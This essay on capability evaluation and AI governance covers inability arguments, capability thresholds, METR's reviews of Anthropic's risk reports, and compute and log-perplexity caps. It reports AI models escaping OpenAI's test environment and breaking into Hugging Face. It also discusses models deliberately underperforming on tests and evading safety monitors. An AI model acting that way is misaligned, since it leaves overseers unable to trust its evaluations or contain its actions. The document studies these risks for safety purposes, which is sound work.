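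### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Bounds that depend on a conjecture are only as secure as the conjecture, and in October 2026 AI refuted a famous one. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of the three has its named value. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps, which is infeasible for a few hundred variables.

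Faster methods exist, but all known ones still take exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. Researchers then showed that if ETH is true, many other problems must be hard too.

They relied on assumptions because they had few alternatives. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright. He acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

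On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time its method takes as roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))),

where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. That contradicts ETH, and the stronger version fails with it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check.

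People believed ETH for reasons similar to those testers have for thinking a model lacks an ability. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes that Bill Gasarch wrote about two years earlier. As reasons, he listed his own opinion and the many failed attempts to find a faster method, though he said those attempts were not mathematical evidence. The failures did show that the problem was hard for people using the methods they had thought of.

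Anthropic disproved two related conjectures in the same month. The first was that no method for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers could take substantially fewer than n² steps. Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. The second was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, where Anthropic reduced the number of steps from n³ to about n^2.9995. These improvements are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no overhead.

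The practical effect of refuting ETH is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the method did not bring any puzzle within reach between September and November.

Computational Complexity adds that the results derived from ETH have lost their support but may still be true. The new method also doesn't help with problems such as planning the shortest tour of many cities. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released earlier that month brought the question no closer to an answer.

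ETH would have been a poor basis for a bound on an AI system even if it had been true. It described how the difficulty of the hardest puzzles grows with the number of variables, which doesn't determine how hard a particular puzzle is. Ordinary programs already solve many 3-SAT puzzles with thousands of variables, because practical ones are often much easier than the worst case. Any bound based on a conjecture also carries the risk that an AI might refute the conjecture.

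### A limit that holds regardless

Information theory provides limits that no new method can overcome. Suppose a computer chooses a 128-bit key at random, with every key equally likely, and nothing about the key leaks out. An AI system gets one guess. Whatever the system knows, its guess g is independent of the key K, so

P(g = K) = the sum over all keys k of P(g = k) × P(K = k)
= 2^(−128) × the sum over all keys k of P(g = k)
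= 2^(−128).

The last sum is 1 because the system makes exactly one guess. The chance of success is about 3 in 10^39. This result doesn't depend on the system's intelligence, training or computing power, or on any conjecture about which problems are hard. Extra guesses raise the chance only in proportion to their number. A system making a billion billion guesses a second for a century would have only about a one in 100 billion chance of success.

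The calculation holds only under strict conditions. Suppose the system also has a long message encrypted with the key. Usually only one key will turn the message into readable text, so the message contains enough information to identify it. The key is then protected only by the time a search would take, and the belief that nobody can find a much faster method is another conjecture. The system might also find a copy of the key in a file, persuade an employee to reveal it, or exploit a faulty random number generator. In all these cases the key has leaked or was never truly random, so the calculation no longer applies.

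### Why sound bounds rarely cover the feared abilities

Suppose a company wants to show that its newest model cannot break into well-defended networks, and the model has failed in 30 independent attempts. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 10% on similar networks with the same scaffold and budget. But an attacker could try more networks or use a better scaffold. The limits on what a model can compute in a single pass don't rule out a break-in either, because the agent writes a lot of text and runs programs. The model almost certainly can't guess the administrator's key, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited software flaws, so they didn't need to guess one.

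The same difficulty arises with most abilities people worry about, such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design and AI research. Skilled people already do these things, at least to some degree, so no law of computation or information forbids them. A proof that a particular model can't do them would have to depend on something specific to that model. Nobody knows how to derive such a limit from the billions of numbers inside it, so testers can only rely on statistics that apply to the conditions they tried.

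These tasks are also hard to define precisely enough for a theorem. A mathematician can state exactly what it means to guess a key or put five cups in order, but no one has an equally exact definition of helping an amateur make a weapon. Such a definition would have to specify what the amateur already knew and which other tools were available.

Information limits are more useful for designing the system around a model. A bank might be unable to show that an AI agent lacks the skill to commit fraud, but it can require every large payment to carry a code made with a secret key the agent has never had access to. The bank then has to protect the key, check the software that verifies the codes, and trust the encryption method. It also has to make sure the agent can't talk an employee into approving the payment.

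## Company decisions that rest on a model being unable

AI companies release models without proof of what the models cannot do. Since 2023 the largest developers have based many release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. When a company releases a model with only ordinary protections because it judges the model to be below a threshold, it is relying on an upper bound on what the model can do.

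The usual support for such a bound is an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question.

### The steps of an inability argument

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure these policies share. The company lists the ways a model could cause harm. Because nobody can test the harmful acts directly, the company designs proxy tasks and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company holds it back or adds safeguards. If the model fails, the company assumes it is probably safe to release.

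In an invented example, a company wants to offer a model through a chat product for six months. It has to show that the model won't enable a criminal gang with no skilled hackers to shut down a hospital's computers.

| Step | The company's claim | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The danger is an unskilled gang attacking a hospital | The model may be more useful to a skilled gang, which the company did not consider |
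| Needed ability | The gang would need the model to find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software | The gang could trick an employee into revealing a password, and need the model only to write the messages |
| Proxy task | Finding flaws in 50 test programs is about as hard | The test programs may be better protected than a hospital's |
| Failed tests | The model found no flaws in 200 attempts at $50 each | A better scaffold or $500 per attempt might have worked, or the model may have held back |
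| Safety margin | The model also failed an easier version of the task, so small improvements would not make it dangerous | A new elicitation method might bring a large improvement |
| Conclusion | The company can safely offer the model in the chat product for six months | Someone may steal the model, or the company may start using it in other products |

The model may still be safe if a step is broken, but its failure on the tests is no longer good evidence of that. Suppose the company thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance the model could enable such an attack within the six months. The tests will reveal that ability only if all five claims before the conclusion hold. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding, there is a 59% chance that all five do. If a harmless model would get a clean result 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about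 10%. If each claim had a 99% chance of holding, the probability would fall to about 1.3%.

### What Barnett and Thiergart think tests can establish

Barnett and Thiergart wrote *Declare and Justify* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. In their companion paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, they accept that tests could in principle rule out some misuse by people. Testers only have to find what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it could do. They can gain an advantage over attackers by fine-tuning the model and testing a version without safety training. But they lose this advantage if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or someone steals them. Good testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they might not outdo a government's hackers. Barnett and Thiergart also think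 it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out enough of what the models could do.

A benchmark on exploiting a common kind of software flaw shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A company that had used the 5% to argue that the model couldn't exploit such flaws would have been badly wrong. This is only one benchmark, though. The original testers also had not tried to find the best possible scaffold, so a careful tester's error would probably be smaller.

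Tests are much weaker evidence about a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit, so testers would need to know its true limit. It might also do badly on the tests on purpose. And if no human has discovered a type of attack, testers have no examples they could use to elicit it.

### Assumptions that developers should declare

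In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind their safety cases. For an existing model, these are that the testers have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the proxy task must also fail the dangerous one, and that the elicitation was adequate. The three assumptions correspond closely to the steps in the hospital example.

Companies also need to know about models they have not yet trained, because a model could be stolen, or cause harm itself, before anyone decides whether to release it. They therefore look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This requires seven further assumptions:

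- The company has considered the threats that the next model could pose.
- The proxy tasks are good measures of the precursor abilities.
- A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursors.
- Testers elicit the precursors adequately.
- The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability is large enough for a test to fall within it.
- The company tracks everything that improves models, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
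- Its forecasts from this information are accurate.

The record in hacking suggests that the gap in difficulty between a warning test and the task it warns about matters most. Models took over AISI's weaker networks months before any model defeated its hardest one. But a company that waited for models to succeed in some runs on the hardest network would have had no warning, because OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on it to succeeding in every completed run.

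Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justifications, where this is safe, and that outside experts review them. Regulators would stop development if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so their rule would immediately stop development of the most advanced models. A government could adopt only the publication requirement, which would let outsiders see which assumption a release depends on.

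### The case for a conditional bound

One reply is that a company rarely needs to know the most a model could ever do, because it is deciding about one model, in one setting, for a limited period. A conditional upper bound with a safety margin may be enough for that decision.

The company controls many of the conditions under which the model is used. It can prevent customers from fine-tuning the model, limit how many tokens they use and watch for attacks. If somebody publishes a much better scaffold in the fourth month, the company can test the model again and withdraw it if necessary. The original bound then only has to hold until the company notices and reacts. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on these measures, because it can't recall the copies.

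In 2025, Anthropic used a bound of this kind in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic based the analysis on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for extending it to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic considered the evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, very reliable work without detection, and less reassuring about other harms.

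The faster AI improves, the sooner new models use up a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the company adds safeguards at a third of that. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, new models will go from the safeguard threshold to the dangerous level in less than six months.

The conditions can also fail. OpenAI had checked the isolation of its test environment before its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. A bound on what the models could do inside that environment would have been useless once they got out. The reply is therefore strongest for misuse through a product the company controls, and weaker for powerful agents working inside the company.

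### Claude Opus 4 and the decision not to wait

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. These safeguards were intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests of the model's knowledge and skills in these areas did not establish that it could give such help, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out and treated that as sufficient reason to apply the safeguards.

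Acting on this uncertainty was easier because Anthropic could still sell the model with the safeguards in place. The safeguards cost money and probably blocked some legitimate questions, but withholding the model would have cost far more.

Anthropic later went further with its sabotage reports, committing to meet its higher reporting standard for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". In the resulting report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. The commitment settled whether a report was necessary, but the report still had to discuss what the model could do.

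In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its rule on stopping development in the third version of its policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reports that the old policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, while the new one allows more flexible responses. One executive justified the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed this change among his complaints about the company, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Failure to show that a model was safe could stop training under the old rule, but may now lead only to more safeguards and a published report.

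### Sixteen employees and an inadequate case

Anthropic made a better-documented inability argument in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's concrete tests had saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

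METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that people are poorly calibrated when answering such surveys. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all answered "no", about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. More importantly, employees' opinions are only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

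METR also objected to how Anthropic's argument defined the harm, because it left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Evidence that the model couldn't replace researchers would not rule out such a speedup.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Some of the additional evidence appeared only after the release, so although it supports the conclusion, Anthropic could not have used it to justify the release.

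Direct testing did not settle the question for the next models either. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not establish one. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success. The judgement is reasonable as a statement of probability, and METR said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

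In its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It used its own tests as a supplement. This kind of outside review can find errors in a company's reasoning, but it is less likely to reveal an ability the company has missed.

### METR's October review

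Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". After recent hacking incidents, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

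Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough threats. One limitation it lists is that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly as models grow. The report declares several of the assumptions on Barnett and Thiergart's list, but declaring them doesn't justify them.

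On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

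The reviewers considered separately whether the risk was low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. Their answer to the second question would have counted against Anthropic if it had needed to convince them before using the models. Their answer to the first is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it becomes less so as capabilities grow, because a low risk that depends mostly on limited ability can rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same.

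### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic either observes or expects, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear.

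The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. No measure of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the true factor would have a 44% chance of being above 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

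Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that the threshold had been met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

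Anthropic did not require proof that the doubling had already happened, and it had good reason to act on expectations. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so waiting for clear evidence might have delayed precautions until after they were needed. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

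Outsiders can't easily check the expectation behind the decision, however. Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected and when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models.

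The immediate consequences are also modest. According to Zinner, the policy's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing safeguards more aggressively. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. An expectation may be enough to justify keeping better records, but a long halt would need stronger evidence.

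### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI's case began like that of Claude Opus 4. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI now gives both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", based on demonstrated ability. AISI's finding that both models took over its hardest simulated network supports the rating. Doubts about whether testing drew out the models' full abilities don't weaken it, because better elicitation could only raise the lower bound on what they can do.

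The successes still have to be relevant to the threshold. A sceptic can argue that a real target would be harder, because AISI's test had no defenders and contained a set-up error. An inability argument depends on failure at the proxy task implying failure at the real one, while a claim of ability depends on the same being true of success. The inference from success is fairly strong here, since the models had to do original security research. Anyone who thinks the models are below the threshold now has to explain why success in every completed run doesn't count.

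### Two default rules

When the evidence is unclear, a company can assume either that a model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, until someone shows otherwise. Anthropic assumed that Claude Opus 4 had crossed one, and OpenAI did the same for Astra when it slowed the release.

The public bears most of the harm if a company wrongly treats a model as below a capability threshold, while the company loses money and time, and its customers lose access to useful answers, if it wrongly treats the model as above. A company that chooses its own rule therefore has a reason to prefer one that treats a model as below the threshold when its capabilities are uncertain.

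Let q be the probability that a model is above the threshold, H the expected harm if it is above and has no extra safeguards, r the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. The safeguards are worth their cost if

q × r × H > c.

The table applies this to 100 models that a company cannot classify. Safeguards cost 1 unit per model and prevent all the harm. Without them, each model above the threshold causes 50 units of harm.

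| Models actually above the threshold | Total cost if all count as below | Total cost if all count as above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 500 | 100 |

With these numbers, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. In the hospital example, a clean test result still left a chance of about 10%, so the company should add safeguards even though the model failed every test. If the precaution were a pause that cost 20 units, the chance would have to exceed 40%. The same uncertainty can therefore justify filters and monitoring but not a pause.

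Whether an untested model counts as above or below a capability threshold also affects how hard a company tries to test it. If it counts as below, the company can avoid safeguards by testing badly. Counting it as above gives the company a reason to pay for thorough tests, because it can then avoid the safeguards only by making a good case that the model lacks the capability.

But that incentive disappears if no evidence can satisfy the rule. Testing cannot prove an upper bound, so a rule that required certainty would permanently treat every model as above every threshold. A workable rule has to specify what evidence is enough, such as a six-month conditional bound that several independent teams have tried and failed to break. It also has to specify who judges that evidence. In the cases above, Anthropic and OpenAI made the decisions about their own models, and METR could disagree with Anthropic's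 reasoning but could not overrule its decision.

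## Proposed limits on training and use

A rule based on what each model can do needs evidence about that model and someone to judge that evidence. Several people would rather set a limit in advance, in units a company can measure without knowing what the model can do. A company that reached the limit would have to stop or accept extra duties, even if no test had shown anything alarming.

This idea gained support after the break-ins of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed.

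The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates, so rules made early may not work, but waiting for more evidence may mean acting only after harm has occurred. The panel also describes an evaluation gap, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use.

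### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A standard estimate for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and outsiders can roughly estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run.

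Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later training as well as pretraining. New York used the same figure in its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. The example model would be above the European threshold and below the American ones. All three laws impose duties on companies that cross their thresholds, but none forbids crossing them.

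The American figure may already be too high to cover many of the strongest models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of these models had advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures include later training, those models do not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

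As training methods improve, the same result takes less compute, so a fixed compute threshold restricts less each year. In the small-model experiments of Patel and Han, the methods of 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute that those of 2019 did. If that held for large models, a result that took 10^26 operations with the 2019 methods would take about 2.3 × 10^24 with the 2025 methods, less than a quarter of the European threshold. A fixed threshold would in effect rise by a factor of 1.9 a year.

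Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticized the laws for a different reason. He argued that they largely assume AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason at length when they answer. His suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits looks weaker after OpenAI's progress in 2026. But a count of training operations still omits the computing power a model uses after release, which can change what it can do.

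The European Commission can change its threshold and designate a model below it. This makes the European rule less rigid, but someone still has to judge the model's abilities.

### A limit on log-perplexity

Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, reflects better methods as well as more compute. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until research on understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

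He did not say where the first limit should be. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse at that level, and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. The model behind OpenAI's first major mathematical results was at about 0.76. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months.

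Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the publication was the company's most important in a while. Pachocki acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Staff at METR also welcomed it. Cotra, who now works there, called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz, who collected these comments on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that perplexity misses "at least half the picture", since it covers only pretraining, and that differences in tokenizers, data and training make scores hard to compare between companies. He still found it highly useful, and thought that the trend within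 each company's models would matter more at first than how companies compared.

### Putting companies on one scale

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He supports sharing the figures and published Anthropic's own, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Readers cannot compare the heights of the two companies' published curves, because each company measures loss on its own private data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes are comparable.

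Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. This difference is easy to remove by dividing a passage's total loss by its number of characters instead of tokens. In reply to this objection, several OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment would not be hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

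The companies would also need a shared text that none of their models had seen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily. Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, although scores on individual datasets sometimes correlated less strongly.

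### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but a company could make the probability tiny instead of zero. If 1% of the test text's tokens contained a Z, and the model gave each of them a probability of one in a billion, its loss would rise by about 0.2, which is nearly the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's mathematical model.

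Overconfidence also raises the loss. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two possible next tokens:

| | Share of choices that are right | Probability it gives its choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99% | 0.47 |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 0.42 |

Model A is right more often, but its rare mistakes raise its loss so much that a limit of 0.45 would stop model B and allow model A. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically and finds that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises enough to match. An auditor who reduced model A's stated confidence to 90% would measure a loss of 0.33 and identify it as the stronger model.

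Kaplan thinks a company could evade a limit in ways like these at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of his reply. Davidmanheim is less worried. He accepts that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial, but thinks the loss after pretraining is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. The disagreement is partly about who does the checking. Without auditors, the limit would depend on companies' good faith. Larsen and colleagues would have competent auditors read the training programs and data, and give any model that looked suspicious extra training to recover anything the company had hidden. Even with auditors, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example if a company replaces next-token prediction with another training objective.

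### What a cap on pretraining leaves open

Kaplan's more basic objection is that reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, as it did with o3. In Faisal's account, Kaplan treats a model's loss as evidence of the least it can do, not the most. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

A cap might also push effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. A company could meet the cap with a weaker pretrained model and then use reinforcement learning to train it much harder, which might make it both capable and less safe.

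Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap would leave, using 19 reasoning models with public weights from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted the equation

capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date,

which accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores. The constant c is how fast models improve if their loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models of the period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress, and Ivanov notes that half speed might even be the right amount.

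He is unsure that it would carry over, and the OpenAI figures are a reason for doubt. On Anthropic's version of the same index, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at practically the same loss. OpenAI released the two models about 11 months apart, so the gain was about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. Reasoning models may have brought a single large jump, but a cap would give every company a strong reason to look for another. Larsen and colleagues think later training could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

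Another problem is that progress could build up unused while the cap holds. Lorica observes that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an overhang. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, AI could quickly catch up with its earlier trend, and anyone who stole the methods could use them straight away. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a later burst of progress does harm only if it outweighs the time gained. They would like it much more if it also limited research into better pretraining.

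### Test scores, and a combination of measures

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but named no concrete metric. Kaplan has since named one, a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured after all training. He would combine it with direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and with a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

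| Quantity | What it measures | Who can check it | How it can fail as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources put into training | The developer in advance, and outsiders roughly from chip use | Better methods need less of it |
| Log-perplexity | Prediction after pretraining | The developer during training, and an auditor with access to the model and a shared text | Later training adds ability without lowering it |
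| Test scores | Success on chosen tasks under chosen conditions | Anyone with enough access to run the tests | Tests saturate, and better elicitation raises old scores |

Test scores come closest to what people worry about, and would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But nobody can measure a score until the model exists, whereas a company can watch the loss fall during training and stop the run. A model might also deliberately do badly on the tests, so a limit on scores needs the same elicitation work as an inability argument.

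Tests of whether a model can evade monitors have a clearer purpose, because if the monitors fail to catch the model, that directly shows they are inadequate. Research acceleration may be the hardest of the three to measure. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

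### Slowing research instead of capping models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days according to the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic can keep improving its methods during the delay and use them in the run that follows. The time could still help the security team a lot, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities does not measure.

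Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The delay to pretraining happens once, but a waiting period would apply again to each such model. The AI Futures Project estimates these median effects:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
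|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For the longer period, the estimates generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are also medians of very wide distributions, from a group whose *AI 2027* scenario in several respects predicted faster progress than has occurred. Their relative sizes are probably more reliable than the number of weeks.

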